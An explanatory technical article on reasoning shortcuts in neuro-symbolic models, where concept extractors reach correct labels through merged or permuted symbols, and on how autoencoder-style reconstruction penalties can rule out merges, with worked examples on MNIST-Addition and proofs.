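# Reconstruction objectives for grounding the symbols of neuro-symbolic models

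## How neuro-symbolic models learn symbols, and how the symbols go wrong

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with explicit rules of logic or arithmetic that people write in advance. The network handles perception and the rules handle inference. For example, a network turns a dashcam image into symbols such as "there is a red light", and a traffic rule turns those symbols into a decision to stop. People can read the symbols, check them and reuse them in another task, but these benefits depend on the symbols meaning what their names suggest. Symbol grounding is the problem of tying an abstract symbol to the right thing in the world.

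Annotating every symbol in every image is expensive, so developers usually train neuro-symbolic models only on final answers, and a model can reach right answers through wrong symbols. One remedy, taken from an older kind of neural network called the autoencoder, is to also train the model to rebuild its input from the symbols it extracted. This is hard to do if the model has given two different things the same symbol. The remedy needs no extra annotation, but it leaves some wrong symbols uncorrected.

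### Adding two handwritten digits

MNIST is a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. In MNIST-Addition a model receives two of these images, say a 3 and a 5, and has to output the sum, 8. Training supplies the images and the sum, never the digits. Manhaeve and colleagues used the task in *DeepProbLog* (2018), which introduced a programming language of the same name that lets a neural network supply the probabilities in a logic program. Apart from the variable names, the core of the program for addition is one line:

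`addition(A, B, S) :- digit(A, M), digit(B, N), S is M + N`

A and B are the images, `digit` is a neural network that sorts an image into one of ten classes, and the rest of the program adds the two digits. The longer follow-up paper, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), compares this program with a plain network that predicts the sum directly from both images. The plain network has to handle a hundred combinations of digits, while the `digit` network only has to tell ten digits apart. DeepProbLog learned faster and became more accurate, although the gap was modest with 30,000 training examples.

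Any model that works this way is a neuro-symbolic predictor. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti et al., 2026) describes the predictor's task in four parts: an input (the two images), concepts (the two digits), a label (the sum), and prior knowledge (the fixed rule that links concepts to labels). A concept is a discrete symbol with an intended meaning, such as "this digit is a 3", and the words "concept" and "symbol" are interchangeable. The concept extractor is the neural network that maps the input to concepts.

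The extractor does not commit itself to one answer. For each image it outputs ten probabilities that sum to one, and multiplying across the two images gives a probability for every pair of digits. The probability of a sum is then the total over all the pairs that produce it:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), over all concept vectors c with rule(c) = y

Here x is the input, y a label and c a concept vector, in this case a pair of digits. Suppose the input shows a 1 and a 2, and the extractor gives the first image a probability of 0.8 for "1" and 0.2 for "7", and the second image 0.9 for "2" and 0.1 for "3". The pair (1, 2) then has probability 0.72. No other pair with nonzero probability adds up to 3, so the sum 3 also has probability 0.72. The sums 4, 9 and 10 share the remaining 0.28. Training adjusts the extractor to raise the average logarithm of p(y | x) for the correct labels.

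Four pairs of digits add up to 3, namely (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0), and the formula counts them all equally. An extractor that puts all its probability on (3, 0) gives the sum 3 a probability of one, and so does an extractor that gets both digits right. The training objective therefore scores the two extractors equally on this example.

### Three ways of using the rule

Predictors differ in where the rule enters, and three designs recur in the experiments on wrong symbols.

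DeepProbLog uses the rule as a layer of the model during and after training. It computes the sum above exactly, so a label that contradicts the extracted concepts has zero probability. The number of concept vectors can grow exponentially with the number of concepts, so DeepProbLog compiles the rule into a compact circuit to keep the computation manageable.

The semantic loss turns the rule into a training penalty. This penalty is the negative logarithm of the same sum, which is weighted and added to an ordinary classification loss. A separate neural layer predicts the label. The model does not use the rule after training, so the predicted label may disagree with the predicted concepts.

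Logic tensor networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. For instance, an "or" between two statements with degrees a and b has degree a + b − ab, so 0.9 and 0.2 combine to 0.92. Training pushes the rule's degree of truth towards 1. At test time, the model takes the most probable concepts and picks the label that best satisfies the rule.

The three designs coincide when the extractor puts all its probability on a single concept vector. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) use this in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* to show that a wrong but definite assignment of concepts that is optimal for DeepProbLog is also optimal for the other two. Switching designs therefore does not remove these wrong solutions, though it may change how often training ends in one, because the designs can behave quite differently while the extractor is uncertain.

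### Reasoning shortcuts

The same study formally defines this fault, called a reasoning shortcut, as a concept extractor that attains the best possible likelihood on the training labels while its concepts differ from the true ones. More data of the same kind or longer training cannot correct it, because the extractor already maximizes the training objective.

Suppose the extractor makes definite assignments. Let g be the true concept vector behind an input and α(g) the vector that the extractor outputs. The extractor has a shortcut if rule(α(g)) = rule(g) for every g in the training data but α changes at least one g. The two kinds of shortcut that matter here are mergings, where two distinct objects receive the same concept, and permutations, where all objects keep distinct concepts but the concepts have changed places.

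A toy version of MNIST-Addition from the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues allows both. Its training set contains only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and the extractor processes each image separately.

| Image shows | Intended concept | Permutation | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Sum for 4 and 5 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
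| Sum for 3 and 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 |

All three columns fit the training data perfectly. In the merging column the images of 2 and of 5 both become "4", and nobody who sees only that symbol can tell which digit was in the picture. In the permutation column each symbol still corresponds to exactly one digit. (The values 1 and 6 come from outside the four digits in use. Since the other six digits never appear, one can always complete the assignment to a reshuffling of all ten.)

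The toy set has only two training examples, and better coverage helps. If 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 are added, the model has to map the image of 5 to "5", because no other number doubled makes 10. This determines the 4 through 4 + 5, the 3 through 5 + 3, and then the 2 through 3 + 2, so no shortcuts remain.

Models can still learn shortcuts when the training data has full coverage. In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained models on MNIST-Addition with all hundred pairs of digits in the training set and an extractor that processed both images together. They trained models of each design until 30 were near-optimal, then checked the concepts those models had learned. Shortcuts appeared in 96.7 per cent of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9 per cent of those with the semantic loss and all of the logic tensor networks. An extractor that processes both images together can, for example,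 swap the two digits without changing the sum.

With a factorised extractor, which processes each object separately and usually with the same network, the figure fell to zero for all three. The doubling argument explains why, since a pair of equal digits c must satisfy α(c) + α(c) = 2c, so α(c) = c. But this argument only works if the training data include the doubles or something equally informative. When the researchers withheld most of the pairs, shortcuts came back even with a factorised extractor.

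### Pedestrians and red lights

The usual example of a shortcut that could cause harm, unlike wrong digits in a toy sum, is a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. This rule simplifies the task in BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes. The two concepts play the same part in the rule, since either one makes the car stop and it may go only if both are absent. An extractor that reports "red light" whenever it sees a pedestrian will therefore produce the right decision every time.

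Label accuracy cannot reveal the fault, either on the training data or on new test data of the same kind. Collecting every combination of pedestrians and lights would not help, because the faulty model and the correct one make the same decision in all of them. The concepts are wrong even though the rule is accurate and complete and the labels contain no errors.

The fault appears when someone changes the rule. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing the extractor in an autonomous ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for people. When someone steps into the road, the extractor outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on. This happens whether the extractor has merged pedestrians into red lights or swapped the two concepts, although both versions passed every test under the old rule.

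Other uses of the symbols have the same problem. The car's explanation for stopping would be a red light that is not there. A formal verification tool might prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but that does not guarantee it stops for pedestrians if the symbol does not track them. If developers later add a rule about stop signs, the extractor may also map stop signs to the corrupted "red light" symbol.

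Marconato and colleagues point out in their 2026 overview that a shortcut does no harm if someone only wants accurate decisions that respect the original rule. But shortcuts undermine interpretation and reuse, which are the main reasons for preferring a neuro-symbolic model to an ordinary network.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input from a compact code. An encoder maps the input, such as an image, to a short list of numbers, and a decoder maps that list back to an image. Training adjusts both to reduce the difference between the output and the original, so nobody has to label the images. Because the code is much smaller than the image, it has to retain whatever distinguishes one image from another. If the encoder gives images of a 2 and a 5 the same code, the decoder will produce the same output for both, and at least one will be wrong.

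A neuro-symbolic predictor can use this approach by treating its extracted concepts as part of the code. The concepts alone are not enough to reconstruct the image, since "this digit is a 3" does not determine the slant or thickness of the strokes. The encoder therefore also outputs style variables, continuous numbers meant to hold what the concepts leave out, and the decoder reconstructs the image from both. In the 2023 study's model for pairs of digits, the decoder turns forty numbers into an image of 28 by 56 pixels. The reconstruction penalty is the term in the training loss that measures how much this image differs from the input. It should be high for the merging in the table above but not for the permutation, because the decoder can learn to draw a 2 whenever the symbol is "4".

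### Scoring labels and symbols separately

A model can predict the right labels from the wrong concepts, so experiments need to score both. Label F1 scores the final answers, such as the sums, and concept F1 scores the symbols. For a single class, such as the digit 3, precision is the share of images classified as 3 that are 3s, and recall is the share of 3s that the model classifies as 3. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. The overall score is the average F1 over all classes, weighted equally and reported here on a scale from 0 to 100. Computing concept F1 requires images with known concepts, so researchers can report it on benchmarks, but a developer without annotations usually cannot.

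A model can score well on labels and very poorly on concepts. On a version of MNIST-Addition with only 16 of the 100 digit pairs in training, Marconato and colleagues measured a label F1 of 99.3 and a concept F1 of 0.2 for the semantic loss. They treat a concept F1 below about 95 as a typical sign of a shortcut.

Concept F1 measures whether each symbol has its intended name but not whether the symbols still carry the information, which matters a good deal for judging reconstruction. An extractor that recognises all ten digits perfectly but shifts every name by one, so that 0 comes out as "1", 1 as "2", and finally 9 as "0", has a concept F1 of zero, because precision and recall are zero for every class. Yet a lookup table with ten entries would turn its output into perfect digit recognition. An extractor that gets everything right except that it classifies every 7 as a 1 has a concept F1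 of about 87 if all digits are equally common, but no table can separate its 7s from its 1s.

A very low concept F1 can therefore result from either kind of shortcut, and telling them apart requires checking which symbols the model used. In the experiment with 16 digit pairs, the DeepProbLog and logic tensor network models that the researchers examined used only three of the ten digit symbols, so they had merged many digits. Concept collapse measures this merging. It is one minus the share of available concept values that the model ever predicts, so a model that uses three symbols out of ten scores 0.7. However, as the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues notes, a model that swaps 0 and 1 shows no collapse, so the measure does not detect that kind of shortcut.

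## The reconstruction penalty

The reconstruction penalty is the expected negative log-probability that the decoder gives to the input. In their 2023 study of reasoning shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues write it as

R(x) = −E[ log p(x | c, z) ], with c drawn from p(c | x) and z drawn from p(z | x)

Here x is the input, c is a concept vector and z represents the style variables. The encoder supplies the distributions of c and z, and the decoder supplies p(x | c, z), the probability of the input given a particular c and z. The penalty is zero if the decoder gives the input a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

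For images, the decoder usually expresses this probability pixel by pixel. *An Introduction to Discrete Variational Autoencoders* (Jeffares and Liu, 2025) works through the case of MNIST digits whose pixels are either black or white. The decoder outputs a probability of white for each pixel, and the penalty is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the actual colours. A white pixel adds 0.11 to the penalty if the decoder's output was 0.9, 0.69 if it was 0.5 and 2.30 if it was 0.1. A pair of MNIST digits has 28 × 56 = 1,568 pixels, so a decoder that outputs 0.5 everywhere incurs a penalty of about 1,087. Programmers often apply the same formula to grey pixels, although this is less theoretically rigorous.

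The expectation matters when the extractor is uncertain. Suppose an image shows a 2, and the extractor gives "2" a probability of 0.8 and "7" a probability of 0.2. If the decoder's reconstruction loss is 100 from "2" and 300 from "7", the penalty is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 300 = 140. The label loss adds up the probabilities of all suitable concept vectors before taking the logarithm, whereas the penalty takes the logarithm first, so every vector with a nonzero probability has to decode well. Uncertainty between two symbols leaves the penalty unchanged only if the decoder produces the same image from both.

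### Why the code needs style variables

An earlier version of the penalty had no style variables. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, a short paper from March of that year, used

R = Σ Σ p(c | x) log p(x | c), summed over all training inputs x and all concept vectors c

This is a log-likelihood that training maximises, so its sign is the opposite of the later formula's. The sum over c is the same expectation written out in full. The important difference is that z is missing. The paper assumes that the true concepts alone determine the input, and according to a footnote, "stylistic" factors such as fonts were left out to save space.

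The experiment fits that assumption. The input is three bits and the label is their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. One small network turns the three bits into three concepts, and a second network, the decoder, turns the concepts back into bits. There are eight possible inputs and eight possible concept vectors, so the concepts can hold all the information the decoder needs.

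Handwritten digits break the assumption that a symbol determines its image, because the strokes of a 3 vary from image to image. If a pixel is white in half of the images of a 3 and the decoder receives only the symbol "3", its best output for that pixel is 0.5. The pixel's cross-entropy loss is then 0.69 on every image, even if the model always assigns the correct symbol.

The extractor could lower the reconstruction penalty by using symbols to describe handwriting. Suppose 4 and 5 are the only digits in the training set that add up to 9. An extractor that processes both images together could then output (4, 5) for thin strokes and (3, 6) for thick ones. The sum stays right and the decoder can infer stroke thickness from the symbols, but the symbols no longer reliably identify the digits. Style variables remove this incentive by encoding handwriting separately.

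For their theoretical result, Marconato and colleagues assume that this division of labour is perfect: the concepts depend only on the true concepts, the style variables depend only on the true style, and the decoder keeps the two apart in the same way. The formula for R(x) does not enforce this, so an encoder that stores the digit's identity in z can have a low penalty even if its symbols are useless.

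### From autoencoders to variational autoencoders

In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues trace the reconstruction penalty to work that Cottrell and colleagues published in 1987. A plain autoencoder maps each input to a single fixed code. The variational autoencoder, which two groups introduced concurrently in papers dated 2014, maps each input to a probability distribution over codes, draws a code from it and decodes that. Its training objective is

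E[ log p(x | z) ] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

In this formula, z stands for the whole code and q(z | x) for the encoder's distribution. The first term is the reconstruction penalty with its sign reversed. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed distribution p(z) that the developer chose. Together they give a lower bound on the data's log-probability, which usually takes too much computation to calculate directly.

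The neuro-symbolic penalty, R(x), keeps only the first term and omits the divergence. If p(z) gives K categories equal probability, the divergence equals log K minus the entropy of the encoder's output, as Jeffares and Liu derive. For ten digits, it is log 10, or 2.30, when the extractor is certain of a digit, and zero when the extractor gives all ten the same probability. The full variational objective therefore has a term favouring indecision about the digit that R(x) lacks.

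Most early variational autoencoders had continuous codes, because it is hard to backpropagate through discrete ones. *Discrete Variational Autoencoders* (2016) addressed this by attaching a smoothed continuous variable to each discrete one and sending only the continuous variables to the decoder. The codes in these models had no prescribed meaning, whereas in a neuro-symbolic predictor the symbols that help reconstruct the image must also produce the right label under a fixed rule.

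Two other penalties are also meant to improve symbols without annotations. Entropy maximisation favours an extractor that uses all symbols about equally often over a batch of images, whereas the reconstruction penalty requires each image's code to determine what that image looks like. Contrastive learning trains the extractor to assign the same concepts to altered copies of an image and different concepts to other images, but it does not require the code to hold enough detail to reconstruct the image.

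### One training step

Suppose a training example consists of images of a 3 and a 5 with the label 8. A training step for a DeepProbLog model with the penalty then goes as follows.

1. The encoder maps the images to ten digit probabilities each and to style variables.
2. The reasoning step adds up the probabilities of all digit pairs whose sum is 8. The negative logarithm of this total is the label loss.
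3. The decoder takes the concepts and the style variables and outputs an image. Comparing this with the original pixel by pixel gives R(x).
4. The training program computes the total loss, −log p(y | x) + η R(x), where η is a weight that the developer chooses.
5. Backpropagation works out how the total would change with each parameter of the networks, and the optimiser moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it.

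Both losses update the concept extractor, while only the reconstruction loss updates the decoder and the part of the encoder that produces style variables. For the semantic loss and logic tensor networks, only the form of the label loss in step 2 changes. After training, the developer can discard the decoder, because predicting a label requires only the concept extractor and the reasoning step.

A model that minimizes both losses at once is optimal for every positive value of η. The weight still matters because training often stops before reaching that point, and because the two losses can have very different scales. A model that guesses evenly among the 19 possible sums has a label loss of log 19, or 2.94. The uninformed decoder described earlier has a penalty of 1,087 if the program sums the loss over pixels, but only 0.69 if it averages it. With η = 1, reconstruction would dominate the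 start of training in the first case but not in the second. A weight that works in one program may therefore be much too large or too small in another.

### Passing gradients through a discrete symbol

Backpropagation requires small changes in the encoder to cause small changes in the loss. Drawing a symbol at random violates this requirement. If the probability of "3" rises from 0.60 to 0.61, the draw usually stays the same, and otherwise it jumps to a different symbol. Continuous style variables avoid the problem if they follow a Gaussian distribution, but concepts need another solution. The program can write each Gaussian draw as a mean plus a standard deviation times random noise. The noise does not depend on the encoder, so derivatives pass through the mean and the standard deviation.

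The most exact method is to sum over all concept values, as in the March 2023 formula. This requires no sampling and gives the correct gradient, but the decoder has to run once for every concept vector. With n concepts of m values each, it runs mⁿ times per input: 8 for the three bits, 100 for a pair of digits and 10,000 for four digits. The full BDD-OIA driving task has 21 yes-or-no concepts and would need more than two million runs. DeepProbLog's compiled circuits do not help, because they exploit the structure of the rule and a neural decoder has no comparable structure. A decoder that drew each digit separately would need 20 smaller runs for a pair instead of 100.

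Sampling needs only one run of the decoder. The simplest version keeps the draw discrete and uses the identity

∇E[ log p(x | c) ] = E[ log p(x | c) ∇log p(c | x) ]

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the encoder's parameters. The program draws a concept vector, records how well the decoder did with it, and uses that score to scale the change in the vector's probability. The resulting estimate is right on average, but Jeffares and Liu warn that it can vary a great deal from one draw to the next, which slows learning.

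A relaxation replaces the discrete draw with a continuous approximation, usually the Gumbel-Softmax distribution from *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016). This distribution builds on an exact method for drawing a category, which *Generalized Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator for Generic Discrete Random Variables* (2020) describes. The method draws a number u between 0 and 1 for each category and converts it into noise, g = −log(−log u). It then adds this noise to the logarithm of each category's probability and picks the category with the largest total.

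For example, if the extractor gives "2" a probability of 0.8 and "7" a probability of 0.2, the logarithms are −0.22 and −1.61. Adding noise of 0.1 and 0.9 gives totals of −0.12 and −0.71, so the draw is "2". The relaxation divides both totals by a temperature τ and applies a softmax, which turns them into positive shares that add up to one. At τ = 1 the decoder receives 0.64 of "2" and 0.36 of "7", and at τ = 0.1 it receives 0.997 and 0.003. These shares change smoothly with the extractor's probabilities, so gradients can pass.

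Continuous relaxation introduces bias because the decoder trains on blends of symbols instead of single ones. Lowering the temperature makes the blends more like real symbols, but *Quantum Variational Autoencoder* (2018) points out that training stops when the variables become truly discrete. Developers therefore start with a higher temperature and reduce it gradually, which adds another schedule to tune.

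The option that needs the least computation is to skip the draw and feed the extractor's probabilities straight to the decoder. This takes one run, adds no noise and lets gradients through without special treatment. However, it no longer computes R(x) as defined above, because the decoder receives the whole list of probabilities instead of a symbol. That list can carry far more information than a choice among ten digits. If the extractor gives "4" a probability of 0.9 for every image of a 2 and 0.6 for every image of a 5, "4" is the most probable symbol for both, but the decoder can easily distinguish them by their probabilities. The penalty is then low even though the model has merged two digits. Sampling reduces this problem considerably, because a single draw carries little information about the exact probabilities.

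### The decoder for pairs of digits

In Marconato and colleagues' 2023 MNIST experiments with a factorised extractor, a single encoder network processes the two digit images one at a time. Three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, convert each 28-by-28-pixel image into 2,304 numbers, and a final layer reduces those to ten outputs, one per digit class. The program then stacks the outputs for the two images.

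The decoder does the reverse for both digits at once. It starts from a grid of 3 by 7 cells with 128 numbers in each and enlarges it in three stages, to 7 by 14, 14 by 28 and 28 by 56. The last layer gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. Because a single decoder draws the whole pair, it can use either digit's symbol when drawing the other.

The paper's published dimensions are slightly inconsistent. The decoder takes a code of forty numbers, but two digits with ten outputs each supply only twenty. The other twenty are presumably style variables, ten for each digit, although the encoder table lists no outputs for them. The decoder table goes directly from forty numbers to the first grid, which holds 3 × 7 × 128 = 2,688. Reshaping cannot increase the number of values, so the table must omit a layer. The published code, Marconato's *Analysis and Mitigation of Reasoning Shortcuts*, is a better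 starting point for rebuilding the model. In that code, adding "rec" to a model's name switches on the reconstruction penalty.

If the missing layer is an ordinary fully connected one, the decoder has about 307,000 parameters, compared with about 680,000 in the encoder for single digits. That is a modest addition for small black-and-white images, but Marconato and colleagues consider reconstruction impractical for complex real-world images. They also count the larger model, extra computation and more complicated training among its drawbacks.

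The 2023 study set the weight η by trying 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10, along with different learning rates. The researchers looked first for the highest label F1 on a validation set, then for the lowest value of the penalty. When they combined reconstruction with other remedies, they kept the best individual weights and searched only for a common multiplier. A developer without images of annotated digits could follow the same procedure, but neither criterion measures whether the symbols are right.

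## Why perfect reconstruction rules out merged symbols

An autoencoder cannot draw two different images from one code, and in their 2023 study Marconato and colleagues turn this into a theorem, Proposition 6. According to the proposition, an extractor that makes definite assignments can minimise the reconstruction penalty if and only if

α(g) ≠ α(g′) for all distinct g and g′ that occur in the training data

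The mapping α from true to predicted concept vectors must be one-to-one on the training combinations. This result requires the penalty to reach its minimum, and it also depends on how the images are generated and how tasks are split between the encoder and decoder.

### What the proposition assumes

The invertibility premise is that the data come from an invertible function f, which turns the true concepts g and the style s into the image, x = f(g, s). For MNIST-Addition, g could be the pair (3, 5) and s the slant and thickness of the strokes. Under this premise, two different combinations of digits and handwriting never produce the same image, so the image determines both the digits and the handwriting.

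In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) use a weaker version, which requires only that the concepts be recoverable from the image. They treat this as a standard assumption, and it is reasonable for most MNIST digits. It fails for a hastily written 4 that could equally be a 9. A decoder might redraw that image perfectly, but we still could not tell from it which digit the writer meant. In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) point out that invertibility also fails when a scene contains two objects that look alike, since swapping them leaves the image unchanged. MNIST-Addition avoids this problem because each digit has a fixed place.

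The proof requires the separation premise, which is the perfect division of roles between concepts and style variables described earlier. Marconato and colleagues also assume that style is independent of the digits, so any digit can occur in any handwriting.

### The proof

Suppose the extractor merges two training combinations, g and g′, into one concept vector c. Take an image of each in the same handwriting s.

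1. The images f(g, s) and f(g′, s) differ, because f is invertible.
2. Both images produce the concept vector c. They also produce the same style variables, because these depend only on s.
3. The decoder therefore receives the same code for both images and produces the same output.
4. That output can match at most one of the two images, so reconstruction is not perfect.

Conversely, if α is one-to-one and the style variables preserve s, a decoder can reconstruct the input perfectly by looking up g from the concept vector, recovering s and computing f(g, s). This works regardless of how the symbols are named, so perfect reconstruction does not rule out permutations.

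The published proof works with probabilities. Under the two premises, the average penalty splits into a part for the concepts and a part for the style:

average R = −E[ log p(g | c) ] − E[ log p(s | z) ]

The concept term is zero only if the decoder gives the true g probability one for every c that the extractor outputs. Two combinations that share a code cannot both have probability one, since their probabilities add up to at most one.

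This version also covers uncertain extractors. Two combinations cannot share a code, even one that the extractor outputs only occasionally. A single combination can still alternate between several codes if there are spare codes. When all hundred digit pairs occur in training, there are exactly a hundred codes for them, so perfect reconstruction forces the extractor to assign each pair a single code.

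The proof has a small gap. It drops the style term and treats what remains as a lower bound on the penalty, which is valid only if the style term is never negative. But style is continuous, so p(s | z) is a density and can exceed one, which makes its negative logarithm negative. The conclusion still holds because the concept term does not depend on the style, so undoing a merge lowers the total whatever the style term's value.

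### What a merge costs

The split also makes it possible to put a price on a merge. Let a and b be two equally likely images with the same code, and suppose the decoder's loss is the squared difference between its output d and the image. For any output,

½‖a − d‖² + ½‖b − d‖² = ¼‖a − b‖² + ‖d − (a + b)/2‖²

The decoder controls only the last term, which is zero when it outputs the average of the two images. The remaining loss is a quarter of the squared distance between them. If a and b are black-and-white images that differ in 100 pixels, the best output is grey at all 100 of those pixels and the loss is 25.

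Given the shared code, the decoder can do no better than assign each object a probability of one half, so the lowest possible concept term is log 2, or 0.69, on each of these images. The cross-entropy loss is much larger for a decoder that treats pixels separately, because it has to output 0.5 in every pixel where the images differ. Its loss is 0.69 for each such pixel, or 69 for 100 pixels. Merging dissimilar images therefore adds much more loss than merging similar ones.

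If a makes up a share q of the images with the shared code, the squared error becomes q(1 − q)‖a − b‖² and the identification loss becomes the entropy −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q). Both shrink as one object becomes rare, so the penalty only weakly favors separating an unusual object from a common one.

### Three sums and one shortcut

The proposition compares whole concept vectors, which in MNIST-Addition are pairs of digits. It does not require two individual digits to have different symbols. A small training set that Marconato and colleagues use elsewhere in the study, containing only the sums 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4, illustrates the difference. A factorised extractor applies the same network to both digits. The study reports no reconstruction experiment on this set, so what follows is a calculation.

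Let k be the symbol the extractor assigns to images of 0. Under the first sum, images of 1 must map to 1 − k, and since no digit is negative, k is either 0 or 1. Under the second and third sums, images of 2 must map to 2 − k and images of 3 to 3 + k. If k = 0, every digit is right. If k = 1, the extractor maps 0 to 1, 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and 3 to 4. This is the only shortcut on these four digits, and it merges 0 and 2 by mapping both to 1.

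| Images show | Code under the shortcut | Sum of the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 0 and 2 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | (0, 4) | 4 |

(*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats this kind of check as a constraint satisfaction problem: do the rules and examples admit exactly one mapping, or several?)

The first case is a decoder that draws one digit at a time, using the same network for both places. It receives "1" for images of 0 and for images of 2, and it cannot draw both. If the three sums are equally common, 0 appears twice as often as 2. The decoder then does best by giving 0 a probability of two thirds, which leaves an average identification loss of 0.64 on these images. The correct extractor has no such loss, so perfect reconstruction excludes the shortcut.

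A decoder that draws the whole pair can reconstruct it perfectly even when two digits have the same symbol. The codes (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 4) are all different, so the decoder can learn to draw 0 and 1 from the first, 0 and 2 from the second, and 1 and 3 from the third. The symbol "1" then means 0 in first place and 2 in second place, and the labels are still right. The 2023 experiments used this kind of decoder.

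Proposition 6 could not have helped here, whatever the shortcut. The rule gives combinations with the same code the same label, so a model that gets every training label right cannot have merged combinations with different labels. These three pairs have three different sums, so such a model cannot have merged any of them. For whole vectors, reconstruction can rule out further merges only where several training combinations share a label.

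### When a whole-pair decoder notices

For addition with a factorised extractor, a whole-pair decoder detects a merge of just two digits, u and v, if and only if the training data contain both (u, v) and (v, u). Two pairs with the same code must have the same sum, so different pairs with the same code must differ in both digits. When only u and v are merged, the only such pairs are (u, v) and (v, u).

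Adding 2 + 0 = 2 to the three sums would be enough to rule out the shortcut. The shortcut would still give the right label, but it would encode both (0, 2) and (2, 0) as (1, 1), so the decoder could not reconstruct both pairs in the right order. The reconstruction penalty doesn't depend on labels, so a developer could even compute it on reversed pairs without knowing their sums.

Reversing the pairs does not always rule out a merge. In the toy training set with 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a shortcut turns both 2 and 5 into "4". Marconato and colleagues use this example in their overview to show how a merge hinders reconstruction, because "4" would have to decode into two digits. This is correct for a decoder that draws each digit separately. But the shortcut encodes the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2) as (5, 4) and (1, 4), so a decoder that sees the whole pair can use the first symbol to decide how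 to draw the second digit. Reversing the pairs does not prevent this, since 2 and 5 never appear together.

On the training set with 16 digit pairs, a whole-pair decoder rules out some shortcuts that merge digits but not others. The even pairs are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8, and the odd pairs are 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9. One shortcut uses only three symbols. It maps 0, 1, 5 and 6 to "3", 2, 3, 7 and 8 to "5", and 4 and 9 to "7". All the sums are correct, but (0, 6) and (1, 5) both become (3, 3), so even a whole-pair decoder excludes it. Another shortcut leaves the odd digits unchanged and maps 0 to 4, 2 to 6, 4 to 8, 6 to 2 and 8 to 4. It merges 0 and 8 and still gets every sum right, but each training pair has its own code, in either order, so a whole-pair decoder can reconstruct them all.

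New combinations may expose such a merge. Under the three-sum shortcut, an image of 2 and 2 has the code (1, 1), so the model predicts a sum of 2 instead of 4. The decoder has learned to draw 0 and 2 from that code, so its output will not match the input. This mismatch can be detected without annotating the image, but the proposition cannot rule out such errors in advance because it covers only combinations that occur in training.

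### Decoders that draw objects separately

Object-centric learning tries to represent each object in a scene by its own part of the code, and some of this research studies decoders that render objects separately. The additive decoders of Lachapelle and colleagues produce one image per object and add the images up. In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (2023), Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues require each pixel to depend on at most one object's part of the code. They prove that an invertible model with such a decoder recovers the separate objects if the scenes are generated in the same way and the parts of an object are not independent of one another.

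This guarantee still allows the model to reorder the objects and to recode each object's part with its own invertible function. The three-sum shortcut stays within these limits. It maps 0 to 1 and 1 to 0 for the left digit, and 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and 3 to 4 for the right digit. Each mapping is one-to-one, and although 0 and 2 both map to 1, they do so in different positions. Separate decoders for the left and right digits would therefore permit this shortcut, just as a whole-pair decoder does.

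Using the same decoder in both positions, without giving it the position as an input, rules this out. Lachapelle and colleagues note that practical object-centric models do share one decoder across objects, although their own theory does not require it. Neither theorem applies directly to digit symbols, since both assume continuous codes. For MNIST-Addition, though, the simpler argument is enough. With one shared decoder for single digits, the proof of Proposition 6 applies digit by digit, so no two digits that occur in training can have the same symbol.

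### When reconstruction is imperfect

A trained decoder does not reach a penalty of zero on handwriting. Grey pixels alone prevent it, because a pixel with a value of 0.5 has a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.69 even if the decoder outputs exactly 0.5. Once the penalty is above its minimum, Proposition 6 supports no definite conclusion about a particular model.

The calculation still gives a threshold. If the rarest training combination has probability p, merging whole combinations raises the average concept term by at least 2p log 2. This threshold is 0.087 for 16 equally common pairs and 0.014 for all hundred. If a model makes definite assignments and its average concept term is below the threshold, it has merged no training combinations.

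A developer cannot observe the concept term, because the program reports only the whole penalty, which also includes the penalties for blurred strokes and imperfectly copied handwriting. Suppose a model merges two of a hundred equally common pairs, and their images differ in 100 pixels. The merge adds 69 to the penalty on two per cent of the inputs, which raises the average penalty by about 1.4. A difference that small between two training runs could easily have another cause. Individual reconstructions are more informative than the average penalty, because a merge tends to produce a recognisable blend of two digits on a few inputs.

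Imperfect reconstruction thus discourages merges but does not rule them out. It discourages them most when the merged combinations are common and look very different. Training may still produce a merge if the decoder is too weak to reconstruct better from separate codes.

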